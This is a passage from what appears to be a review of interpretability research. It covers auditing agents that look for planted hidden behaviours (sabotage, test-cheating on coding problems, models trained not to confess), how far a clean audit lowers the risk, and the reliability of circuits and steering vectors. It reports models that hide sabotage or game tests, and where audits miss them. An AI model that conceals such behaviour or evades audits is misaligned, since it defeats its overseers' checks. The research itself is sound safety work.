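With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools used a second model to write many varied inputs for the model under audit:

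- **Text completion** has the model continue plain text outside the chat format, and raised success to 58.0%.
- **User sampling** has the model write the user's next message, and raised it to 53.2%.
- **Prefilling** writes the beginning of the model's reply for it, and raised it to 51.6%.

Without the second model, the same three techniques did no better than chat alone. The agent often failed to use them well, and it never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

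Five tools worked with the model's activations. Two were steering vectors, and the others were a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens (which reads out the model's next-token prediction at a middle layer) and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations). Their average effect depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models:

| Behaviour planted with | Training against confessing | Change in success from tools that use activations |
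|---|---|---|
| Documents | Less effective method | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Less effective method | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | More effective method | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | More effective method | −3.8 points |

Success on one kind of model was thus a poor guide to success on another, even for the three best tools. Text completion with varied inputs succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, but on the hardest group, in the last row of the table, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. The 56 models provide good evidence about differences between behaviours and training methods, but they all have the same base model, so they are closer to one case than to 56 as evidence about whether a tool works on other base models. Sheshadri and colleagues released a second set of models based on Qwen 3 14B, but their main results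 come from Llama.

Average success rates hide some large effects. For example, one behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation that appeared only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. In one model with this behaviour, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles. The autoencoder's features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government.

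In another case, the audit failed even though the sparse autoencoder gave the agent a useful clue. The model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. One of the active features represented the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about coding and never tested for this form of cheating.

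### How planted behaviours differ from natural ones

Finding a planted behaviour shows that the auditor's method can detect that behaviour, trained in that way, in that base model. Researchers plant behaviours so that they know the right answer and can count how often the auditor misses it, which they can't do for behaviours that arose by themselves.

The main concern is that planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work showing that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, easily interpreted part of a model's representations, whereas a natural behaviour might be more spread out. The way researchers plant a behaviour also matters, since models trained on documents about their behaviour admitted to it more readily than models trained on examples, perhaps because they had learned a description of it. A model that picks up a behaviour from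 rewards in training might not learn such a description.

An auditor can also compare a fine-tuned model with its base model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) did this neuron by neuron, and the changed neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. For a released chat model, a similar comparison would also turn up every intended change, from politeness to coding skill.

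A real model may also have many unplanned faults. In Treutlein and colleagues' test, even the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which nearly hid two of the three saboteurs. If the benign models had behaved as well as the released ones, average scores alone would have been enough to identify all three.

### Whether a steering effect is specific

The least successful tool in AuditBench, a steering vector meant to make the model more honest, reduced the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. The vector evidently did more than make the models more honest.

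Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, propose a way to test whether a steering effect is specific to the chosen direction. Their main case is a direction in Qwen3-14B meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. They computed it from pairs of examples by averaging the differences between their activations. The test goes as follows:

1. Set the strength of the steering so that it changes the model's output probabilities on unrelated prompts by a fixed amount.
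2. Measure how far the steering shifts the model's preference towards the non-sycophantic answer on 128 items.
3. Repeat this with 960 comparison directions, each set to cause the same amount of change on the unrelated prompts. One third are fully random. Another third are random within the eight dimensions that capture most of the variation in the activations. The rest use the original pairs, but with the two examples swapped in a random selection of pairs.
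4. Pass the direction only if it clearly beats all three groups, both on average and on the items where it works least well.

The direction did not pass. On average it beat every direction in the first two groups, but four of the 320 directions made from swapped pairs beat it, slightly too many for the 1% threshold Luo and colleagues had set in advance. On the items where it worked least well, it failed against all three groups. Fully random directions produced 26% of its effect on average, and directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to it (where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated) produced 73%.

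The four directions that did better were close to the original, with similarities between 0.80 and 0.93. A near copy should work nearly as well, so the failure on the average is weaker evidence against the direction than it first appears. The 73% figure is stronger evidence against the claim that this particular direction controls sycophancy, because many quite different directions would have produced most of the same effect.

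Luo and colleagues also checked that a direction can pass. Steering towards French passed in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and steering away from toxic text passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. All three of these cases no longer passed under slightly looser statistical assumptions.

They then tested directions meant to reduce sycophancy on new items. On 1,024 fact-checking items, the directions for Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma-3-27B all failed the full test, and none reliably improved accuracy. Another set, used on Qwen and DeepSeek with two scoring methods, paired each fact with a user who was wrong about it and a user who was right. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, steering improved the score when the user was wrong, which is the result a sycophancy study would normally report. In three of the four, it also lowered the score when the user was right, so the steering seems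 to have made the models contradict users in general.

The effect failed the specificity test in all eight combinations of model, data and scoring, including the original one, although these are far from independent. Luo and colleagues take such a failure to mean only that specificity has not been established, because the test may be too weak to detect some specific effects. The result also depended on the format of the answers. When people rated the models' free-form answers to the paired facts, DeepSeek gave more correct answers to users who were wrong and did not get worse with users who were right. Qwen, which had done better on one of the automatic scores, showed no reliable improvement.

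### How developers rate these tools

Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, according to Anthropic's interpretability team (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Auditors who read only what a model writes may therefore miss more, so developers increasingly need tools that look inside the model.

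The team used to aim mainly for a full account of how models work, but it now gives priority to safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months, including investigations of why Claude took unwanted actions. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes that team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards practical problems on which it can measure progress.

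### What it means when an audit finds nothing

If an auditor looks for a behaviour and does not find it, either the model does not have it or the auditor missed it. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) argues that it is extremely hard to prove that a model contains no mechanism for deception, because researchers may simply have missed it, and nobody knows how much of the model they would need to understand to be sure. An audit that finds nothing can still make the behaviour less likely. How much less depends on the detection rate, the share of models with the behaviour in which the same audit would find it:

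chance after a clean audit = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Here p is the chance, estimated before the audit, that the model had the behaviour, and d is the detection rate. The formula assumes the audit raises no false alarms.

Suppose that Anthropic runs the audit that Treutlein and colleagues tested on a new model and finds no sabotage. Suppose also that the chance of sabotage beforehand was 10%, an invented figure. With a detection rate of 37%, for example, the chance afterwards is 0.1 × 0.63 / (0.1 × 0.63 + 0.9), or about 6.5%. The answer depends heavily on which detection rate applies:

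| Detection rate | Where the rate comes from | Chance of sabotage after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | The researcher and the agent together caught three saboteurs out of three | 0% |
| 37% | The 95% lower bound for three out of three | 6.5% |
| 33% | The agent alone caught one out of three | 6.9% |
| 22% | Average over all tools on the hardest models in AuditBench | 8.0% |

For overt sabotage, the full audit reduces the chance from 10% to between 0% and 6.5%. This range may be too favourable, because the lower bound assumes independent cases and all three saboteurs came from the same model. If Anthropic relied on the agent alone, a clean result would be much weaker evidence.

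Treutlein and colleagues did not measure a detection rate for concealed sabotage. The 22% figure is only a rough substitute, because it comes from other behaviours, another base model and an agent that had ten guesses. If that rate applied, the audit would hardly change the estimate.

Each detection rate also applies only to the behaviour it was measured on. In AuditBench, one tool gave the agent summaries of automated test conversations, many of them about high-stakes sabotage. Compared with chat alone, the agent's detection of models that defer to users rose from 17 to 41 of 64 runs with these summaries, but its detection of models that put animal welfare first fell from 60 to 37.

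## How findings change with the items tested

The narrowest test of whether a finding generalizes changes only the items and keeps the model, the task and the wording of the prompt the same. For example, a circuit that picks "Mary" in one sentence should also pick "Anna" in another sentence of the same form. Researchers can repeat the analysis on a new sample of items, or check whether a result that holds on average also holds for each item. These two tests can give different results, because an average can be stable across samples and still describe many individual items badly.

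### A circuit as an estimate

Patching measures how much one connection matters on one item. To find a circuit for a whole task, researchers average this effect over a dataset and keep the connections with the largest averages. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats each average as an estimate of the connection's average effect over every item the task could include. Another dataset will give slightly different estimates, and may therefore give a different circuit.

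They identify four steps at which differences can enter:

- **Single items:** They patched every connection in GPT-2 small on each item separately, without any approximation. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across items was often close to half its mean.
- **Approximation:** With attribution scores in place of real patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.
- **Averaging:** Researchers can combine the scores in several ways. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a different way of averaging the scores and disabling connections led to two circuits, with 10 and 28 connections, that had only 3 in common. Both disagreed with the full model on about 20% of items.
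- **Selection:** A cutoff then turns small differences in scores into the presence or absence of a connection.

An invented example shows how much the cutoff can matter. Suppose that in one model, connection A has a true average effect of 0.50 and connection B has one of 0.48, and the circuit has room for only one. If the standard deviation between items is 0.25 and the two effects vary independently, B will have the higher measured average in about 29% of datasets of 100 items. If an approximation doubles the standard deviation, this rises to 39%. With 10,000 items, it would happen in less than 1% of datasets at either standard deviation.

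### How far circuits move between samples

Méloux and colleagues measured the combined effect on three tasks: indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement (choosing a singular or plural verb to match a noun), and greater-than (predicting a later year than the one in the prompt). For each combination of model and task, they created 100 datasets by bootstrapping, which means drawing items at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed, until the new dataset is the same size. Each new dataset leaves out about 37% of the original items.

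They then used EAP-IG to search for a circuit for each dataset. This method computes attribution scores using the gradient averaged over several points between the clean and corrupted prompts.

| Task | Model | Average overlap between circuits | Items on which circuit and full model disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 8% |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 80% |
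| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 75% |
| Indirect object identification | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 11% |
| Indirect object identification | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 66% |
| Indirect object identification | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 69% |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 21% |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 21% |

The average overlap was 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 72% of their connections.

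The Llama results are hard to interpret because most of the circuits did not work well. On indirect object identification, the circuits disagreed with the full model on about two thirds of items, so the search may have failed to find a good circuit. The circuits may also have been very small. In a related comparison on the same task, the Instruct model's circuits had 3 to 12 connections, and swapping just one of six connections lowers the overlap to 5/7 = 0.71. On subject-verb agreement, the Llama circuits were fairly stable but disagreed with the model on at least three quarters of items, so stability does not guarantee that a circuit is right.

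When Méloux and colleagues generated new datasets instead of bootstrapping, the circuits overlapped by 0.79 on average. This is surprising because a bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing new data of the same size. The bootstrap figure of 0.56 may therefore overstate how much a circuit would change in a new study.

Some connections recur far more often than others. Méloux and colleagues obtained 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small by varying both the data and the analysis settings. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in any of these circuits. Of those 464, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and fewer than ten in more than 80%. It is much safer to claim that those few connections take part in the task than that any one of the 330 circuits is the whole mechanism.

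### How much of the instability is noise

Results might be unstable because the model has several circuits for the same task, as Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2. Testing too few items or using a crude approximation would also make results unstable, and researchers can address both problems. Méloux and colleagues leave open how much each cause contributes.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reduced the instability by changing how the scores are calculated. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient on the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. The paper's method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation at that step, then adds the results. For example, suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in two steps, first by 0.9 and then by 0.1, with a gradient of 1 in the first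 step and 5 in the second. EAP-IG gives a score of 1 × 3 = 3. CEAP gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, which is the change in the output that these gradients imply.

CEAP was tested by comparing the circuits it found in four samples of 1,000 items, drawn from a pool of about 10,000. Each comparison used a single template, because wording also affects the circuit. In two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least about as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more, and were about as faithful. Some of the variation between samples therefore came from the scoring method rather than the models.

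Faithfulness can also vary greatly from one item to the next, which Wu and colleagues consider mostly harmless. Faithfulness is the circuit's behaviour divided by the full model's, so it becomes extreme when the full model gives the right answer only a slightly higher logit than the wrong one. Suppose a circuit's logit difference is 0.5 higher than the model's on every item. The circuit scores 4.5 / 4 = 1.13 on an item where the model's difference is 4, but 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 on an item where it is 0.1, although the circuit is equally far from the model on both. Researchers can avoid the problem by averaging both quantities over the items before dividing.

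The choice of items may matter less than the choice of analysis. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification with 15,840 combinations of settings. The settings were all based on published practice and included five samples of prompts. Of the combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median overlap between two circuits was 4%. Mahale then reduced each circuit to a short statement of its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. These statements differed between two circuits 73% of the time. Using the same prompts lowered this by only 0.1 percentage points, whereas using the same metric to evaluate the circuits lowered it to 59%.

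This is consistent with the findings of Méloux and colleagues, because fixing one setting leaves the others free to vary, and a statement this coarse would not change if a few connections were swapped. The circuits also contained real information, since among circuits of the same size the statements differed 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random circuits. But the most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers and the second most common placed it in late ones, so two teams that study the same model with the same items can still reach opposite conclusions.

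### Components recur across items, but neurons rarely do

Li and Subramani looked for a separate circuit on every item. They gave five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families 1,000 items from each of six tasks: addition, true-or-false logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of science exam questions. They measured how much the circuits had in common as follows:

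1. For each item, take the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores as that item's circuit.
2. Define the task's circuit as the components that appear in at least half of the items' circuits.
3. Calculate reuse, the share of an item's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. If an item's circuit has 24 components and 21 of them are in the task's circuit, reuse is 21 / 24 = 88%.

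With EAP-IG, the median reuse was 88.6%. Repeating the procedure with individual neurons inside the MLP blocks gave a median of 3.9%. A second attribution method gave a similar contrast, 78.4% versus 4.5%.

The high figure for components is less informative than it looks, at least for the Gemma models. In Gemma 2 2B, each item's circuit has 24 components, and on average 20 or more of them are MLP blocks, of which the model has only 26. Two circuits made entirely of MLP blocks would have to share at least 22 of their 24 components. High reuse therefore mainly reflects MLP blocks getting high scores on every item. Circuits in the Llama and Qwen models include many more attention heads, so the figure is more informative for those models.

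Li and Subramani also tested whether the circuits were specific to their tasks. They disabled a task's own circuit, then the circuits of the other five tasks, and compared the loss of accuracy. Disabling the task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling the others when the circuits were made of components, but by 29.4 points more when they were made of neurons. Both results held when they replaced activations with their averages instead of zeros.

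The component circuits are unspecific because they share most of their parts, which fits the high overlap between tasks mentioned earlier. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Disabling such general-purpose parts harms performance on the task, which makes the circuit look important, but it would harm performance on almost any other task as well.

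In Gemma 2 2B, the only model in which Li and Subramani tested sparse autoencoder features, the features behaved much like neurons rather than combining the advantages of neurons and components. They were about as specific as neurons, and their average reuse was 17%, compared with 9% for neurons and more than 90% for components.

Indirect object identification was an exception. Li and Subramani found 256 features that at least half of the items shared. Disabling all of them left the model's accuracy at 100%, while disabling each item's own most important features cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the shared features represent the template and that the features selecting the name differ from item to item.

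This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' account of the task. A name mover head copies whichever name it attends to, so the same head can work on every item even if "Mary" and "Anna" activate different features. A claim about what a head does can therefore hold for items that a list of active features would not cover. However, the models in this study had at most 4 billion parameters and none of the tasks required long answers, so larger models or more open-ended tasks may show a different pattern.

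### Why steering backfires on some items

A direction combines contributions from many parts of a model, so it should depend less than a circuit does on which parts a sample picks out. *CircuitSteer* (2026) gives a small example from Gemma-2-2B. For sycophancy, circuits from different samples of examples had an average overlap of 0.58, but the steering vectors built from them had a cosine similarity of 0.97. For a second behaviour, the figures were 0.77 and 0.90. Steering also had nearly the same effect across samples.

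However, a direction that hardly changes between samples can still fail on many items. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. One behaviour was short-sightedness, with questions such as whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. For each behaviour, Braun ran 250 questions through the model twice, once with the answer that shows the behaviour filled in and once with the other answer. The steering vector was the average difference in activations between the two runs. Braun then added it to the model's activations on 500 new questions and measured how the logit difference between the two answers changed.

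Steering worked on average, but it made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least reliable.

More training questions would not have helped much. For most behaviours, a vector based on 150 questions had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to one based on 500. The 150 questions were among the 500, which inflates the similarity somewhat, but the result still suggests that the average was well estimated. Braun also tried seven ways of prompting the model when computing the vectors, and none was consistently more reliable. The unreliability seems to come from how much the items differ from one another.

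Two measures predicted which behaviours would be unreliable. The first is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each question's own difference in activations and the steering vector. Suppose two questions give differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1). The steering vector is their average, (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to it. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), but the similarity is only 0.32, so the steering vector describes neither question well.

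The second measure is how well the steering direction separates the activations for the two kinds of answer:

separation = distance between the two averages / typical standard deviation within each group

If the averages lie at −1 and 1 along the direction, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a separation of 4, and the groups hardly overlap. A standard deviation of 2 gives a separation of 1, and many activations for one answer lie among those for the other. Behaviours with higher agreement or greater separation showed larger effects on average, and fewer questions showed an effect opposite to the one intended.

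Researchers can calculate both measures before steering. The measures identify behaviours that are unreliable to steer, but not the particular questions on which steering will backfire. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) also finds that steering success is predictable. The paper measures whether a layer represents a concept in a form already aligned with the model's output. This measure correlated with the strength of the steering effect at 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the group of concepts.

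### Refusal across different kinds of request

The studies above tested new items of the same kind as the old ones. Research on refusal has also tested other kinds. Researchers found the original refusal direction by comparing harmful and harmless requests, but chat models also decline some requests because they are incomplete, require an ability the model lacks, or treat the model as a person.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied 11 categories of refusal in three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They calculated a direction for each category by comparing 32 prompts that a model should decline with 32 harmless ones. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for any two categories typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost unrelated. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another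 than to those for unclear or impossible requests.

Sampling noise cannot explain these differences. When Joad and colleagues drew new sets of 32 prompts from the same category, the resulting directions had an average similarity of at least 0.95. A researcher who resampled only harmful requests could therefore have found almost the same direction each time and missed the directions for other categories.

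Despite these differences, steering along the directions had very similar effects. Joad and colleagues tested them on 100 prompts that a model should decline and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. In Gemma, steering along any of the 11 directions raised refusals to at least 92% on both sets, and none made the model better at telling the two sets apart. The other two models behaved similarly, with a few exceptions. In Qwen, for example, the direction for incomplete requests left both rates close to 50%.

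Differences are hard to see when rates are this close to 100%. But Joad and colleagues found the same trade-off with weaker steering, although refusals rose somewhat more gradually for some directions.

The reason the model gave for refusing did change with the direction. When Gemma was steered along the direction for requests that treat it as a person, it cited its own limitations in every refusal. With the direction for requests for professional advice, it always cited safety or ethics. Features found with a sparse autoencoder may explain this difference. Some were active in refusals of many kinds, while others were specific to one or a few categories. The 11 directions seem to be different mixtures of these features.

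With the wider set of requests, a single direction can therefore still control how often these models refuse, but the models do not represent every kind of refusal along the same direction.

### What to report about the items

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat circuit discovery on at least 100 bootstrap datasets and report the average overlap between the circuits. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if this average is at least 0.8. Of the eight combinations of model and task in their bootstrap results, only subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small reaches that threshold. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a circuit will stay the same if changes to the dataset are within a set limit.

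A single threshold is of limited use because overlap depends on the size of the circuit. Researchers should instead publish how often each connection appeared across the resampled datasets, so readers can see which connections appear consistently and which barely met the cutoff. They should also report how well the circuit matches the model on new items and how much disabling it harms unrelated tasks. Claims about what a head does, or about a few connections that appear in nearly every sample, are most likely to pass these checks, while a complete list of connections or neurons will usually change.

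A report on a steering vector should give both its average effect and the share of items on which it backfired, for example "steering raised the logit difference by 1.2 on average and lowered it on 28% of 500 new questions". A report on any direction should also describe the kinds of items used to find it. If they were all harmful requests, the accurate label is "a direction for refusing harmful requests", even if versions computed from resampled items agree closely.

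## How findings change with the wording of the prompt

A circuit can stay the same across new examples with the same sentence structure and still change when the same task is posed with a different structure. In subject-verb agreement, "The teacher next to the parents" and "The teacher that the parents like" both need a singular verb. A person would choose the verb in both by finding the subject and ignoring the other noun, but a language model may use different components for each.

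### Two groups of templates

Wu and colleagues tested how the wording of a prompt affects the circuits found in GPT-2 small. They used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement items written in different templates. The circuits were large enough to stay, on average, within 20% of the full model's behaviour. They then measured the overlap between every pair of circuits and found that the templates fell into two groups. Circuits shared many of their connections with others in the same group but almost none with those in the other group.

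Noise in the search cannot explain this pattern, because it would also have lowered the overlap within each group. The scoring method, CEAP, should also help. Wu and colleagues proved that when a model's output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP ranks the branches by the size of their patching effects. In the same case, EAP-IG can rank a branch that changes the output by 2/3 above one that changes it by 1.

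Circuits also depended on the template in the other two tasks Wu and colleagues tried, indirect object identification and greater-than, and in Pythia-160M. They doubt that researchers can ever find one comprehensive circuit for a task, since people can phrase it in countless ways. They also warn that an intervention on a circuit may not work as intended on an untested template.

One possible remedy is to train models in which most weights are zero. Such models have smaller circuits, so they might have to use the same circuit for every template. Wu and colleagues tested this on models that Gao and colleagues had trained on code. One task was to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark, and the other was to predict what follows "else" or "elif" in Python.

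Circuits were no more consistent across prompt templates in a sparsely trained model, with 3.7 million nonzero weights out of 110 million, than in a similarly capable ordinary model. On the quotation task, circuits for different templates overlapped by 0.37 in the ordinary model and 0.31 in the sparse one. On the other task, the overlap was 0.39 in both. Among the sparse models tested, those with fewer nonzero weights had more overlap between templates, but they also had more overlap between circuits for the two different tasks, so the sparsest models may just reuse more general-purpose parts.

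### Rewording an instruction

The templates in that study differ in grammar, but many prompt changes are smaller, such as asking the same question in a different way. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) tests such changes in language models that grade text, a job developers often give them.

One prompt asked "On a scale of 1 to 5, how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" In the reworded version, the model had to "rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence on a scale from 1 to 5". A further version also renamed the labels in the prompt, for example from "Sentence:" to "Input:". As a baseline, Feldhus and colleagues split the original prompts into random halves and compared the circuits from the two halves. The table gives the overlap between circuits of 100 connections:

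| Model and task | Two halves of the original prompts | Original and reworded | Original and reworded with new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity of two sentences | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whether one sentence implies another | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammar | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity of two sentences | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
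| Gemma-3-12B, whether one sentence implies another | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.42 |

On average, rewording the instruction changed the circuit about as much as resampling did, although the two figures differ by as much as 0.21 within a row. The comparison slightly understates the effect of rewording relative to resampling, because each half contains fewer prompts and so gives a noisier circuit. Renaming the labels had a clearly larger effect. Even then, the components in the two circuits overlapped by 0.51 to 0.66, so the circuits shared many heads and MLP blocks but connected them differently.

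### How to read a transfer table

Researchers also use a transfer test, because the overlap between two circuits does not show whether they do the same thing. They find one circuit on prompts of type A and another on prompts of type B, then run each circuit on both types with the rest of the model disabled.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* contains a small example from Pythia-160M. In the standard task, the prompt has five unrelated words, a target word, ten distractor words and then the first five words again. The model has to produce the target. A shorter version leaves out the distractors. The circuits for the two versions overlapped by 0.54, and they had these accuracies:

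| | Tested without distractors | Tested on the standard task |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit found without distractors | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| Circuit found on the standard task | 88.9% | 92.4% |
| Full model | 88.4% | 98.7% |

Scores are best compared within a column of the table, because the two kinds of prompt may differ in difficulty. The circuit found on the standard task is more accurate than the circuit found on prompts without distractors, by 12 points on the standard task and by 6 points on prompts without distractors. If each circuit were specialised for the prompts it was found on, it would be the more accurate of the two on those prompts.

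The paper summarises this result as a transfer efficiency of 96.7%, which is the circuits' average score on each other's prompts (84.7%) divided by their average score on their own (87.6%). Averaging hides a difference between the two directions. The standard circuit transfers fully, while the other loses some accuracy, perhaps because it lacks connections that help the model ignore distractors.

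In a more extreme example from GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found one circuit for the prompt "The senators like to watch television shows and" and another for "The teachers the parent", with an overlap of only 0.13. On the senators prompt, the full model gave the right verb forms 35 percentage points more probability than the wrong ones, and the circuit from the teachers prompt preserved 26 points of this. On the teachers prompt, the full model gave the right forms 12 points more, but the circuit from the senators prompt gave the wrong forms 22 points more. Circuits with little in common can therefore still transfer in one direction. However, this is a single pair of prompts, so it doesn't show how common either result is.

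### Transfer between variants of a task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran transfer tests on a much larger scale. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks by changing the grammar, complexity or subject matter, such as active versus passive sentences, two people versus three, or names versus single letters. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, though not every model on every task.

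For each variant, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit from 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others. They counted a transfer as failed if the borrowed circuit's faithfulness fell short of the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. They compared 136 pairs of variants:

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
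| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding means keeping track of which thing belongs where. A prompt might state that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, then ask what box D contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item listed had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for different positions also overlapped less the further apart the positions were, from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth.

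In most pairs, transfer worked in only one direction, possibly because one circuit includes what the other needs plus something more. For instance, a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama also worked for adding two, but the circuit for two numbers did not work for three. Rai and colleagues point out that the two variants could also use distinct mechanisms that partly overlap.

The seven pairs without transfer in either direction are the best evidence that a model handles two versions of a task differently. Four come from indirect object identification and three from entity binding. They make up about 5% of the 136 pairs, but this figure is not an estimate of how often rewording changes the mechanism, because 101 of the pairs come from entity binding, many pairs share a variant, and Rai and colleagues chose which variants to write.

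Overlap was a poor predictor of transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer.

### One circuit that combines two mechanisms

Researchers often write items in several templates and average the attribution scores over all of them. To see what happens when the items do not share a mechanism, Rai and colleagues deliberately mixed two tasks in equal parts and searched for a single circuit. With addition and entity binding in Llama, the faithfulness scores were:

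| Circuit found on | Tested on addition | Tested on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for addition and entity binding do different things. A negative score means that the circuit did worse than the model with every component disabled. But the circuit from the mixture of the two tasks was at least as faithful as each task's own circuit. Of its connections, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for entity binding, and 2% in neither.

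A circuit that is highly faithful on a varied set of prompts may still combine several mechanisms, each active on some of the prompts. A researcher who had only this circuit could easily mistake it for a single mechanism that the model uses on all of them.

### Different circuits that do the same thing

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* provides the most thorough evidence that different circuits can work the same way. Its main experiment used the copying task described above, which is the same for rare and common words. The experiment varied how common the words were but kept the prompt's layout fixed, so it tested a change in surface form but not in wording.

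The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training data, and added a control condition with words from all four bands. They searched for circuits in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using three separate samples for each condition, which gave 75 circuits (5 conditions × 5 models × 3 samples). The search method, ACDC, patches connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output.

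In all five models, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the difference was too consistent to be due to chance. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Circuits for rare words were also larger in every model except the smallest. From these results alone, one might conclude that the models have special circuitry for rare words.

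The transfer tests gave little support to this conclusion. In the 410-million-parameter model, circuits for the two rarer bands were 96.5% accurate on the two more common bands, and circuits for the more common bands were 91.7% accurate on the rarer ones. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the corresponding figures were 92.1% and 71.7%. The researchers attribute the gap between the two directions to circuit size, since the larger circuits for rare words contain most of the connections in the smaller ones.

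A more targeted test asked whether the connections specific to one band help mainly with that band:

1. Keep only the connections that appear in the circuits for all five conditions.
2. Add the connections that appear only in the circuits for one band.
3. Measure how much accuracy rises on that band and on the others.

In the largest model, accuracy rose by 76 percentage points on the band's own words and 73 points on the other words, a transfer efficiency of 97%. The same number of random connections raised accuracy by 1 point. Across the five models, transfer efficiency ranged from 81% to 97%. The small advantage for the band's own words disappeared when the researchers set disabled activations to zero instead of to their values on another prompt. This check is weaker for the larger models, which scored close to zero when disabled activations were set to zero.

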